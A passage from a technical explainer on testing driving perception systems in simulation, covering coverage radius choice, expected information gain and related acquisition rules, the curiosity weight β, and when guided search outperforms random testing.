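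If failures fill only 1% of the six-dimensional space, the bound for covering them falls to about 1,900 tests. That is still far more than a budget of a hundred, and it doesn't include the tests used to find the failures.

Adding conditions also changes what $\delta$ means. If two tests differ by 0.05 in each of three conditions, they are 0.087 apart and count as duplicates at $\delta = 0.1$. If they differ by 0.05 in each of six conditions, they are 0.122 apart and count as different. A tester who adds three conditions and keeps the old $\delta$ therefore makes the search stricter about what counts as a duplicate.

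One way to avoid this is to measure distance by the largest difference in any single condition. The balls then become boxes, which fit together without gaps. Covering the space with boxes of side 0.2 takes 125 tests for three conditions and 15,625 for six. This requires fewer tests because the standard is looser, since the corner of a six-dimensional box is 0.245 from its centre in ordinary distance.

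### The scale of each condition

Li and colleagues varied two braking distances from 5 to 15 metres and the sun's height from 0° to 90°, and rescaled all three to run from 0 to 1. A $\delta$ of 0.1 would then equal 1 metre of braking distance or 9° of sun height. If they had varied the sun's height only from 0° to 30°, the same $\delta$ would have equalled 3°. The range of a condition is often arbitrary, but after rescaling it determines how finely the search examines that condition.

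It is better to start from a tolerance $t_i$ for each condition, meaning the smallest change worth distinguishing, and to measure distance in those units:

$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{x_i - x'_i}{t_i}\right)^2}, \qquad \delta = 1.$$

With tolerances of half a metre for both braking distances and 3° for the sun, the parameter space measures 20 by 20 by 30 units, and covering it takes at least 2,865 tests instead of 239. The tester can see how each tolerance affects this minimum. For example, relaxing the sun's tolerance from 3° to 6° halves it.

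A fixed tolerance can still be wrong in parts of the range. Raising the sun from 3° to 6° may turn severe glare into mild glare, while raising it from 60° to 63° probably changes nothing. Using the logarithm of the sun's height would help, because it makes the step from 3° to 6° as large as the step from 30° to 60°. Malkomes and colleagues list precision that varies across the range as an open problem, along with conditions that have no natural distance between their values, such as the type of vehicle ahead.

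### Why coverage percentages don't compare

Suppose a search has found nine failures, spaced evenly on a grid in the target where both scores run from 0.8 to 1. The same nine failures cover 100% of the target at $\delta = 0.05$, 64% at $\delta = 0.03$, and 7% at $\delta = 0.01$.

Changing $\delta$ can even reverse the ranking of two searches. Suppose the failure region runs from 0 to 1 along a single condition. Search A runs ten tests from 0.10 to 0.28, spaced 0.02 apart, and search B runs three tests at 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83.

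| | Covered at δ = 0.01 | Covered at δ = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Search A | 20% | 45% |
| Search B | 6% | 100% |

A fine resolution favours the search that ran more tests in the region, and a coarse one favours the search that spread its tests out. Malkomes and colleagues used radii that ranged from 0.08 to 0.5 on three of their four main problems and a radius of 35 nanometres on the glass problem, so the coverage recalls they report can't be compared across problems. Comparing methods on the same problem is fair, though a different method might do best at another radius. Li and colleagues report coverage for their CARLA test without stating $\delta$, so a reader can't tell how much the figures depend on it.

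A tester can avoid some of this by reporting coverage at several values of $\delta$, which takes no extra simulation. Another option is fill distance, which is defined without $\delta$ but still depends on how the tester scales each condition or score.

### Choosing δ from repeated runs

A tester can measure the noise before the search begins. The following procedure is for a search that covers two failure scores, and it ends with a step for conditions.

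1. Pick about five scenes spread over the parameter space, including some that fail and some near the threshold.
2. Run each scene four times with identical settings, reloading it every time. Use the same machine and the same load as in the search.
3. For each score, calculate the variance within each scene, average the variances over the scenes and take the square root. This gives $\sigma$. If the two scores differ, use the larger figure.
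4. Multiply by 3.5. By the formula above, two runs of the same scene will then count as different only about 5% of the time.
5. Compare the result with the step size of the scores and with the smallest difference that would change an engineer's decision. Use the largest of the three as $\delta$.
6. Put $\delta$ into the volume bound. If the bound exceeds the budget, choose a coarser $\delta$ or a smaller target, and say so in the report of the results.
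7. To set the tolerances for conditions, change one condition at a time in a few scenes until the average score moves by more than $\delta$. If the engineers need less detail than that, use their figure.

If $\sigma$ is 0.03, step 4 gives a $\delta$ of about 0.10. An engineer who needs to distinguish scores 0.05 apart can do so by running every test four times and averaging the results, which halves $\sigma$. But for the target where both scores are at least 0.8, this raises the lower bound from 2 runs at $\delta = 0.10$ to 24 at $\delta = 0.05$, because the search needs at least six tests and runs each of them four times.

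The repeats in step 2 add up to twenty runs. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* reports an average of about 13 minutes for a CARLA driving scenario, so twenty runs would take a little over four hours. At an hour per run, they would take twenty hours and use a fifth of a 100-run budget. Twenty runs estimate $\sigma$ to within about 20% if the noise is similar everywhere. If one scene varies far more than the others, the average hides the difference, and the tester should use a larger $\delta$ or repeat tests in that part of the space. The same runs also provide the noise variance $\sigma^2$ that a Gaussian process surrogate needs.

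Rare, large deviations are harder to deal with. In early tests by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 cm. Twenty runs would miss an event that rare 94% of the time. Chance and colleagues recommend tracking the largest deviation instead of the average, and increasing the number of repeats tenfold at a time until the tester is confident that the largest deviation stays within the tolerance. Few testers would have time for that at an hour per run. A quicker safeguard is to rerun every failure the search reports two or three times before anyone tries to fix it, though this doesn't catch failures that the search missed because a run happened to pass. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers that predict from a single run whether a test is flaky, with F1 scores of 82% to 96% on three set-ups. A tester with enough past runs to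 train such a classifier could use it to decide which tests to repeat.

### A repeatable simulator can still be wrong

Repeated runs measure precision, which is how closely a simulator's results match one another. Chance and colleagues distinguish this from accuracy, which is how closely the average result matches a reference such as the real world. If a simulator draws sun glare too faintly, the detector might find the pedestrian in all 1,000 runs. The measured $\sigma$ would be zero, and the procedure above would allow a very fine $\delta$, but the map would still put the edge of the failure region at the wrong sun height. Correcting this error requires data from outside the simulator; averaging more runs doesn't help.

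In MetaDrive, the other simulator Osikowicz and colleagues used, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios changed outcome over ten runs, although the scenes were simpler than in CARLA and the driving system was different. But the MetaDrive scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists, so these tests couldn't reveal a missed pedestrian, however repeatable they were.

Testers can look for signs of simulator bias without road tests by comparing simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that in most cases, failures found in one simulator can't be reproduced in others. In its example, a lane-keeping system failed on a road in two simulators, Donkey and BeamNG, but completed the same road in a third, Udacity. At least one of the three must be wrong about that road, even if each gives the same result on every run. If two simulators place the edge of a failure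 region 5° of sun height apart, searching with a $\delta$ of half a degree locates the edge precisely in one simulator but adds little to what the tester knows about real roads.

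## How does expected information gain choose tests, and can it be combined with coverage?

A test can be worth running even if it adds no coverage, because its result may change the surrogate's predictions for other conditions. Expected information gain (EIG) scores each test by how much the tester can expect to learn from it. It comes from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that grew out of a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley.

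The tester first chooses an unknown quantity $\theta$ to learn about. Entropy measures the uncertainty about it. If $\theta$ has several possible values with probabilities $p_i$, its entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits, which is zero when the tester is certain and largest when all the values are equally likely. EIG is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the test:

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H[\theta \mid \mathcal{D}] - \mathbb{E}_{y \mid x, \mathcal{D}}\Big[H[\theta \mid \mathcal{D} \cup (x,y)]\Big].$$

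Suppose the detector fails whenever the sun is below a threshold height, which is equally likely to be 10°, 20°, 30° or 40°. The entropy is 2 bits. A test at 25° is equally likely to pass or fail, and either result leaves two possible thresholds, or 1 bit, so the expected gain is 1 bit. A test at 15° has a one in four chance of passing, which would identify the threshold, but a failure would leave three possibilities (1.58 bits), so the expected gain is 0.81 bits. A test at 60° is certain to pass, so its expected gain is 0. The test at 25° therefore has the highest EIG of the three, and a second test is enough to identify the threshold.

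Entropy is one of many possible measures of uncertainty. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual justification for using it. If the tester had to publish a probability for every value of $\theta$ and were scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the true value, EIG would be the expected improvement in that score from the test. The score does not depend on how the knowledge will be used, so the choice of $\theta$ matters a great deal.

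### The Gaussian-process formula

With a Gaussian process surrogate, $\theta$ is usually the whole function $f$, meaning the detector's score under every condition. That is an infinite number of unknowns, but Li and colleagues prove that the information a test at $x$ provides about $f$ equals the information it provides about $f(x)$ alone. This is because the measured score $y$ differs from $f(x)$ only by noise, so once $f(x)$ is known, the rest of the function doesn't help predict $y$.

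Information is also symmetric: $y$ reveals as much about $f(x)$ as $f(x)$ reveals about $y$. The program can therefore compare the entropy of $y$ before and after learning $f(x)$. A bell curve with variance $v$ has entropy $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e v)$. Before the test, the variance of $y$ is $\sigma_t^2(x) + \sigma^2$, where $\sigma_t^2(x)$ is the surrogate's predictive variance after $t$ tests and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If $f(x)$ were known, only $\sigma^2$ would remain. Subtracting one entropy from the other gives

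$$I(f_x; y \mid \mathcal{D}) = \tfrac12 \log\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_t^2(x)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If each failure score has its own independent surrogate, the gains add up.

In the low-sun example, the tester had found that the detector missed the pedestrian in 80% of frames with the sun at 5° and in 20% at 25°. The example had no noise, which would make the information gain infinite at every untested sun height, so the table assumes a small amount of noise. Its columns show the gain in nats for three standard deviations of that noise.

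| Next test | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° again | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10° | 0.42 | 2.15 | 4.44 |
| 15° | 0.53 | 2.48 | 4.78 |
| 45° | 0.80 | 2.99 | 5.29 |

EIG prefers 45° in every column, since the surrogate knows least about it.

### A search that ignores its own failures

The formula for predictive variance uses the positions of the tests but not their scores, as *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) and *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) both point out. If the detector had passed at 5° and failed at 25°, the table would be the same. With a fixed kernel and noise level, the tester could list all hundred tests before running the first, so a bad failure at 5° would not make the search more likely to try 7°.

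Software usually re-estimates the kernel as results come in, so the results do influence the choice of tests, but only through the estimate of how quickly scores vary. Reflecting every score about the default guess of 0.4 would turn the 0.80 at 5° into 0.00 and the 0.20 at 25° into 0.60. Failures and passes would change places, but the estimated kernel and the next test would stay the same.

Expected information gain also depends on the assumed noise variance $\sigma^2$, which the tester has to choose if the simulator is deterministic, as Li and colleagues assume. In the table, reducing $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.001 adds about 2.3 nats to every untested height, so the differences between heights hardly change. The gap between 10° and 45° stays at about 0.85 nats because, when the noise is small, it is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of their standard deviations. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.1 more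 than halves this gap.

An exact rerun at 5° also has an expected information gain of about 0.35 nats, or half a bit, however small the assumed noise is, but in a deterministic simulator it would provide no information. A tester can easily prevent such reruns by removing finished tests from the list of candidates.

### Choosing a better unknown

A test at 45° is more useful than one at 10° for learning the whole curve of scores. But the tester wants to know where the detector fails, and the rule gives as much weight to the difference between 5% and 10% of frames missed as to the difference between 45% and 50%. When $\theta$ was the height at which failures stop, the same definition of EIG gave a test at 60° a value of zero.

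*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows that tests can provide a lot of information about a function but almost none about the part someone wants to predict. In its example, the goal is to predict a function between 0 and 1, using a Gaussian process whose correlations become negligible within a few units. The tests are at $M, 2M, \ldots, M^2$. For $M = 10$, the ten tests between 10 and 100 each add about 0.35 nats of information about the function, or 3.5 nats in total, but reveal practically nothing about its values between 0 and 1. As $M$ grows, the total information goes to infinity while the information about that interval goes to zero.

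They also found that a rule rewarding information about the model's parameters did worse when it had more inputs to choose from, because larger collections contain more obscure inputs and the rule tended to pick those. A tester who widens the range of conditions to be safe could run into the same problem.

### Aiming at the edge of the failure region

One alternative is level-set estimation, which means learning which side of the failure threshold each condition lies on. The surrogate gives each condition a confidence interval. The program classifies a condition as a failure if its whole interval is above the threshold, and as a pass if the whole interval is below it. In the low-sun example, with a threshold of 0.5, the 95% interval at 10° runs from 0.53 to 0.87, so the program can classify 10° as a failure without running a test there. The intervals at 15° and 45° both contain 0.5, so those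 heights remain undecided.

The straddle rule, which was compared with ECI in the 2021 experiments, measures how far this interval extends beyond the threshold. Unlike plain EIG, it uses the predicted mean, so earlier results affect where the search goes next. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (2022) traces the rule to Bryan and colleagues in 2005, who found it the best of several rules but warned that all of them tended to test the edges of the parameter space too often. Uncertainty is usually high there because a point at the edge has tested neighbours on only one side.

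The rule's factor of 1.96, which sets the width of the interval, is conventional. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) replaces it in each round with the square root of a random draw from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The new factor has a median of about 1.2 and exceeds 1.96 in about 15% of rounds. Most tests therefore fall close to the predicted edge, but a few fall where the prediction is much less certain. The tester doesn't have to adjust the factor for the length of the search or the number of candidates.

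Tracing the edge of the failure region suits a tester who has to write a rule such as "do not drive with the sun below 17°". It is a poor way to collect failures, because few tests fall inside the region. In the drug-discovery experiments with MOC-CAS, straddle found the fewest acceptable molecules of all five methods on the virus protein. Straddle also needs adapting when there are several scores, and *Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search* did this by targeting a different score's threshold in each round.

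### Making the failure region the unknown

A more direct choice is to let $\theta$ be the failure region itself. Neiswanger, Wang and Ermon (2021), in *Bayesian Algorithm Execution*, provide a general method for this, called InfoBAX. It applies to any property that an algorithm could compute if tests were free. For the failure region, the algorithm would test every condition on a fine grid and keep those that fail. InfoBAX runs this algorithm only on the surrogate:

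1. Draw many possible score functions from the surrogate.
2. Run the algorithm on each one, which produces a collection of possible failure regions.
3. For each candidate test, estimate how much knowing the region would narrow the prediction of its score.
4. Run the simulator at the candidate with the largest expected narrowing.

Step 3 again relies on the symmetry of information. It takes the most computation, and Neiswanger and colleagues offer several approximations. The simplest replaces the algorithm's output with its execution path, the list of all the points it visited and the scores it found there. This approximation is unsuitable for finding a failure region because the algorithm visits every condition. Its path therefore contains the whole function, and the rule becomes $\tfrac12\log(1+\sigma_t^2/\sigma^2)$ again. A tester looking for failures needs the version based on the output.

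On problems such as finding the shortest route through a network, InfoBAX needed up to 500 times fewer evaluations than the original algorithm. Testers wouldn't run that algorithm in full when each simulation takes an hour, so the comparison doesn't show how many evaluations InfoBAX would save over a coverage search.

### Information about the predictions that matter

Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) keeps the scores as the unknown but restricts attention to conditions the tester cares about. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to a 1992 paper by David MacKay. The tester specifies a distribution $p_*$ of target conditions, for example the sun heights that cars meet on a given route. EPIG is the information that a test is expected to provide about the score at a random target $x_*$. For a Gaussian process it comes to

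$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_* \sim p_*}\Big[-\tfrac12 \log\big(1 - \rho^2(x, x_*)\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation that the surrogate currently predicts between the scores measured at $x$ and $x_*$. If the only target in the low-sun example is 15°, a test at 10° provides 1.15 nats about it, and a test at 45° about 0.005. Plain EIG ranked the two the other way round.

EPIG also rewards tests that reveal something about many conditions at once, which plain EIG does not. In the earlier example, ten unrelated scenes each have a 20% chance of failure, and ten fog scenes have a 15% chance of all failing together. Testing one fog scene reveals the results of the other nine, but plain EIG treats all ten as a single unknown worth 0.61 bits because their results are always the same. An unrelated scene is worth 0.72 bits, so plain EIG wrongly ranks it first, as ECI does. EPIG averages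 the information a test gives about each of the twenty scenes, which comes to 0.30 bits for a fog scene and 0.04 for an unrelated one.

With a Gaussian process, though, EPIG has the same limitation as plain EIG. If the kernel and targets are fixed, the correlations depend only on where the tests are, so the failures found so far don't affect which tests are chosen next. A tester could fix this by updating $p_*$ after every test to favour conditions where the surrogate predicts a likely failure or a result close to the threshold.

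Another option is to change the surrogate. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies EPIG to a pretrained model for tabular data, which predicts a label from the labelled examples it receives as input. For each candidate test, the method tries every possible label and computes how each would change the predictions at the target. A "fail" and a "pass" can have different effects, and a test scores zero only if neither label would change the prediction.

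### When plain information gain is enough

Plain EIG is the right rule for a tester who wants an accurate model of the scores across the whole range. A team that hasn't settled its failure thresholds may want this, because a surrogate that is accurate everywhere works for any threshold chosen later. Plain EIG also makes sense for the first few tests, before there are any failures to follow up.

Expected information gain also works well for a model with a few parameters that matter in themselves. If the share of missed frames follows an S-shaped curve with distance, the tester may want to know the distance at which the detector misses half the frames and how steeply the curve rises there. The purpose of the search is then to learn those two numbers, and the information gain would generally depend on the results so far.

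All of this assumes that the model is roughly right. Abdulsamad and colleagues point out that EIG uses the model twice, once to predict the results of a test and once to update beliefs afterwards, so a wrong model can make a useless test look highly informative. Their remedy plans for the worst case among all models within a certain distance of the tester's own. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets how far the tester trusts the model. For a single test with a Gaussian process, their formula works out as

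$$\tfrac12\log\!\left(1 + \frac{\alpha\,\sigma_t^2(x)}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is plain EIG with the noise variance divided by $\alpha$. The estimated gains become more modest, but the candidate with the largest predictive variance still wins. This protection therefore wouldn't redirect a search whose kernel is wrong about how quickly the detector's scores change.

### Deriving a rule that also rewards coverage

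*Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li et al., February 2026, revised May 2026) adds information gain to a coverage objective. It derives the combined objective from active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston in which an agent acts to avoid surprising outcomes.

The first step is to write the tester's goals as a probability distribution $p(y)$ that gives desirable outcomes a high probability. The surprise of an outcome is $-\log p(y)$, so undesirable outcomes count as surprising. Let $s$ be the unknown the tester wants to learn about, and let $q$ denote the surrogate's predictions. For a test at $x$ that the tester hasn't run yet, the expected free energy is

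$$G(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{q(y,s\mid x)}\big[\log p(s\mid x,y) - \log q(s\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(y\mid x)}\big[\log p(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term concerns what the test would reveal about $s$, and the second is the expected surprise. Turning this into something a program can compute takes two approximations:

- **The surrogate stands in for the true model.** The program can't know the true belief about $s$ after the test, $p(s \mid x,y)$, so it uses the surrogate's own updated belief, $q(s \mid x,y)$. The first term then becomes minus the expected information gain.
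- **Fixed preferences stand in for the outcome distribution.** The program replaces $p(y \mid x)$, which depends on the test, with the preference distribution $p(y)$, which is the same for every candidate.

The result is $G(x) \approx -I(s; (x,y)) - \mathbb{E}[\log p(y)]$, so minimising $G$ rewards both information and desirable outcomes.

Li and colleagues next set the preferences to $p(y) \propto e^{-h(y)/\beta}$, where $h(y)$ measures how far an outcome falls short of the goal. A large $\beta$ flattens this distribution, so outcomes matter less. Substituting this distribution and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the general rule, which is to choose the test that maximises $\beta I - \mathbb{E}[h]$.

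For targeted search, the shortfall is the part of the target set that would remain uncovered after the test. Its total volume, $\text{Vol}(S)$, is the same for every candidate and drops out. With $s = f$ and the shortcut from earlier in the section, the rule becomes

$$\alpha(x) = \beta\, I(f_x; y \mid \mathcal{D}) + \mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\Big[\text{Vol}\big(N_\delta(Y \cup \{y\}) \cap S\big)\Big].$$

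Setting the curiosity weight $\beta$ to zero leaves a pure search for coverage in the space of scores. The coverage volume includes what earlier tests covered, but that part is the same for every candidate, so only the newly covered volume affects the ranking.

$G$ is not in general an upper bound on expected surprise, though Li and colleagues present it as one. If it were, it would be natural to minimise it. For example, when a test settles a fifty-fifty question and the surrogate is exactly right, the expected surprise is 1 bit, but $G$ is zero because the information gain of 1 bit cancels it. The combined rule may still work well, but the case for it rests on experiments and the plausibility of rewarding both terms, not on the bound.

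The derivation also doesn't fix $s$. Li and colleagues set it to the whole function, so their information term is plain EIG, which gives no extra weight to failures. Their criterion wouldn't pick the fog scene either, because an unrelated scene scores higher on both chance of failure and plain information gain. A tester could instead let $s$ be the failure region and use InfoBAX for the first term, but each test would take more computation.

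### How β changes the choice

In the low-sun example, let the target set be all scores from 0.5 to 1, with $\delta = 0.1$ and an assumed noise of 0.01. The failure at 0.80 already covers scores from 0.7 to 0.9. The surrogate's predictions give the following values for two candidate tests.

| Next test | Expected new coverage | Information (nats) | Total, β = 0.01 | Total, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
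| 10° | 0.100 | 2.15 | 0.122 | 2.25 |
| 45° | 0.042 | 2.99 | 0.072 | 3.03 |

The rule picks 10°, near the known failure, at $\beta = 0.01$ and 45° at $\beta = 1$. The two angles score equally at about $\beta = 0.07$, where the extra 0.84 nats at 45° offset the lost coverage. Around $\beta = 0.05$, a test at 15° scores higher than both.

These values of $\beta$ don't carry over to other problems, because $\beta$ converts nats into units of volume. A test can add at most the volume of one ball to coverage, so coverage can't change the order of two candidates whose information gains differ by more than that volume divided by $\beta$. With two scores and $\delta = 0.1$, a ball has an area of 0.031, so a difference of 0.031 nats decides the choice at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 20$, which Li and colleagues set for their detector, 0.0016 nats is enough. Halving $\delta$ divides these figures by four.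 Reducing $\delta$ without lowering $\beta$ therefore moves the search towards pure information gain, and so towards a sequence of tests that hardly depends on the results.

The revised paper contains a sign of this in a different application, monitoring chemical plumes. There the second term rewarded better decisions about where to send a response team, rather than rewarding coverage. With $\beta$ fixed at 5, the combined rule and plain EIG had identical averages on every measure in two of the three tasks, apparently because the information term outweighed the second term. In the third task, choosing which of six possible sources to repair, the combined rule with the same weight reduced the expected loss to 3.59, compared with 23.3 for plain EIG.

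Li and colleagues also tried a weight that changes during the search. It rises when information is small relative to the improvement in decisions and falls as the uncertainty that matters for the decision shrinks. The changing weight gave a lower expected loss than the fixed weight in all three tasks. In one task, a rule that ignored information had a slightly lower expected loss than the changing weight (0.025 against 0.028), but the changing weight led to better decisions as measured against the true source. The driving experiment kept $\beta$ fixed.

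### How large β has to be

A companion paper addresses how much curiosity is enough. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, require that at every step

$$\beta_t \ge \min_{x} \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_t(y)]}{I(s; (x,y) \mid \mathcal{D}_{t-1})}.$$

For at least one candidate, the information multiplied by $\beta$ must equal or exceed the expected shortfall. They prove two results under this condition.

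The first concerns learning. It requires $s$ to have separate possible values, like the four sun heights at the start of this section, and a finite initial entropy $H_0$. Wrong values of $s$ must also predict a shortfall that is larger than the true value's by at least $A$ on average. Then $T \ge \beta H_0/(A\epsilon)$ tests are enough to bring the expected probability of the wrong values down to $\epsilon$. The proof bounds the average over all $T$ tests, so it guarantees that the error is low at some point, but not necessarily after the last test. The bound can also be very loose. For the four heights, with $\beta = 1$, $A = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, it gives about 277 tests, while halving the range finds the answer in two.

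The second result is closer to the detector problem, because it covers a Gaussian process. It bounds the total regret, $R_T$, which is the sum over all tests of the true shortfall $r$:

$$R_T \le \bar\beta_T\,\rho_T + L\Big(\sqrt{\zeta_T} + \sqrt{2/\pi}\Big)\sqrt{C\,T\rho_T} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} B_t.$$

Here $\bar\beta_T$ is the largest weight used, $\rho_T$ is the most information that $T$ tests could provide, $L$ limits how steeply $r$ can change with the score, $C$ depends on the noise, and $\zeta_T$ sets the confidence level. $B_t$ is the largest gap between $r$ and the shortfall $h_t$ that the program uses in round $t$. If $\rho_T$ grows slowly and the gaps shrink to zero, the average regret per test also shrinks to zero. A larger $\beta$ makes the bound worse, so in theory the best choice is the smallest weight that meets the condition.

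A coverage goal satisfies the smoothness assumption, since moving a ball slightly changes the covered volume only slightly, but it doesn't satisfy the assumption of a fixed $r$. In the low-sun example, the shortfall after a passing test is 0.5 at the start of the search, when nothing is covered, and zero after the same score once the whole target is covered. Any fixed $r$ therefore differs from at least one of these values by 0.25 or more. The gaps between $r$ and the shortfall could shrink to zero only if $r$ matched the final shortfall. That shortfall is the same for every score the detector can produce, so a bound on that $r$ wouldn't favour failures over passes. For any other $r$, the sum of the gaps grows in proportion to the number of tests, and the bound becomes uninformative.

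A fixed weight $\beta$ will eventually be too small to meet the condition if the target set contains scores that the detector never produces. Part of the target then stays uncovered however long the search runs, while the information available from each new test keeps shrinking. For example, if 0.1 of the target is unreachable, $\beta$ must be at least 2 when the best test would yield 0.05 nats, and at least 10 when it would yield 0.01 nats.

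The minimum weight the theorem requires also depends on the assumed noise. At the start of the low-sun search, it is about 0.08 if $\sigma$ is 0.01 and about 0.04 if $\sigma$ is 0.001, even though the simulator is the same. So the theorem gives no reliable minimum for a deterministic detector test. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a search with a smaller weight may still work well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees may be conservative.

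Their experiments show both sides of the trade-off. In a one-dimensional optimisation problem, a weight of 0.3 gave lower regret than weights of 1, 3 and 6. In a problem with six possible states and only one informative action, a weight of 0.05, the smallest of three tested, was too low for consistent learning. When they gave the program a shortfall measure with a constant bias, regret kept rising roughly linearly, as expected from the term $\sum B_t$.

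Their practical advice is less clear. They suggest raising $\beta$ when the expected information gain is small, but also lowering it as the surrogate becomes more confident. Both conditions usually hold late in a search, so the two suggestions conflict. They also recommend starting with a moderate weight and raising it only while the estimation error keeps falling, but measuring that error requires knowing the true answer, as they did for their simulated plumes. A tester with an unfamiliar detector could instead draw a few dozen possible score functions from the surrogate after the initial tests, run the whole search on each with several values of $\beta$, and use the value that covers the most. These trial runs need no simulator time, but any mistakes in the surrogate will affect them.

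## When does guided search beat random testing?

Random testing picks the conditions of each test at random, evenly over the parameter space, and ignores the results of earlier tests. If a failure region fills a share $p$ of the space, each test misses it with probability $1-p$, so the chance that $n$ tests hit it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.01$, 100 tests give a 63% chance and about 300 give 95%. In general, a 95% chance takes about $3/p$ tests.

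The number of conditions doesn't appear in this formula. If a tester adds a condition that makes no difference to the detector, the failure region fills the same share as before and random testing works just as well, while a grid with ten levels per condition becomes ten times larger. Conditions that do matter usually shrink the share. Suppose the detector fails only when every condition lies in a particular fifth of its range:

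| Conditions that matter | Share of the space that fails | Tests for a 95% chance of one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 74 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 373 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 9,361 |

At an hour per run, the last figure comes to about 13 months on one machine. Separate weaknesses also increase the number of tests needed, because the tests must hit each one. Ten regions that each fill 0.1% of the space have the same total size as one region that fills 1%, but a 95% chance of hitting all ten takes about 5,300 tests.

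Covering the failure region takes more tests than hitting it once. With three conditions scaled from 0 to 1 and $\delta = 0.1$, a ball of radius $\delta$ around a test fills 0.42% of the space, so a point well inside the failure region has a 34% chance of lying within $\delta$ of at least one of 100 random tests. Random testing therefore covers about a third of the region, whatever its size, provided it is much bigger than a ball. The best possible arrangement of 100 tests covers 42% of the whole space, so guidance can hardly help if the detector fails nearly everywhere. If it fails in 5% of the space, dividing that volume by the volume of a ball gives a minimum of only 12 tests to cover the region, so guided search could do much better than random testing even after allowing for overlap between balls.

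Random tests can also all run at once, and they don't rely on a surrogate model that could be wrong. The share of them that fail is an unbiased estimate of the share of the test space where the detector fails.

### More failures, less coverage

*Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) compares random testing with optimisers that look for the Pareto frontier. The main system tested was an industrial automated parking system with a path planner, a path follower and a detector that uses a laser scanner. In the simulator Prescan, a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstacle. The tests varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian started walking. A test failed if the car came too close to the pedestrian while moving too fast.

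One competing method was NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm that creates new tests from the most dangerous ones so far. Another, OMOPSO, moves a swarm of tests towards the best results. Each method had 2,000 tests, and the researchers repeated every search ten times.

To measure coverage, they first ran a grid of 15,625 simulations and kept the failing ones as a reference set $Z$. For the set $A$ of failures that a method found, their measure is the average distance from a reference failure to the nearest failure in $A$:

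$$\text{CID}(A, Z) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z}\ \min_{a \in A} d(z, a).$$

Coverage inverted distance (CID) resembles fill distance but takes the average instead of the maximum, so a small missed region affects it less. Lower values are better. A missed region that holds 2% of the reference failures and lies 0.5 from the nearest failure found adds only 0.01 to CID.

The columns below show the average CID under three definitions of failure, from loose to strict. Each column is labelled with the share of the grid that failed under that definition.

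| Method | 3.6% fail | 0.6% fail | 0.4% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.073 | 0.171 | 0.272 |
| OMOPSO | 0.106 | 0.326 | 0.451 |
| NSGA-II with a reward for diversity | 0.153 | 0.243 | 0.313 |
| NSGA-II | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.438 |

Random testing has the best average in every column, although under the strictest definition its lead over the two versions of NSGA-II was not statistically significant. In one run under the loosest definition, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random testing found 89, but NSGA-II's failures were tightly clustered. NSGA-II also tended to find its first failure sooner, so it is the better choice for finding a single counterexample but not for mapping the conditions under which the detector fails.

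The same run shows that random tests are useful for estimating how often the detector fails. They found 89 failures in 2,000 tests, which gives a failure rate of 4.5%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. The grid's 3.6% is just inside that range. The same calculation with NSGA-II's 429 failures would give 21%, about six times the grid's figure.

Sorokin and colleagues also explain why this kind of optimiser covers failures poorly. With two scores, the target set is an area but the Pareto frontier is at most a curve, so it can't fill the target. In general, the frontier has at least one dimension fewer than the target set, and they argue that the same holds for the test conditions that produce the frontier. That last inference can fail when many conditions share the worst score, as in the example of the pedestrian at dusk, where every distance from 40 to 80 metres scored 90%. Even then, the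 optimiser's goal gives it no reason to spread its tests across that range.

The argument doesn't apply to ECI or other rules that reward coverage directly, and the study tested none of them. The most similar method it tested was a version of NSGA-II that rewards diversity. This version added a score for distance from earlier tests and replaced some weak candidates with random ones. On average, these changes closed about half the gap to random testing.

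Random testing clearly beat guided search under all three definitions on the second system, a classifier of handwritten digits. But at least 18% of that system's grid failed, so random tests found failures easily.

Earlier studies disagree about whether genetic or random search produces more varied tests, and the choice of measure may be part of the reason. One of those studies used the average distance between failures, which can rate clustered failures as more varied than evenly spread ones. For a single condition ranging from 0 to 1, ten failures at 0 and ten at 1 have an average distance of 0.53, while twenty evenly spaced failures average 0.37, even though the two clusters leave everything between them untested.

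### Rare failures in several places

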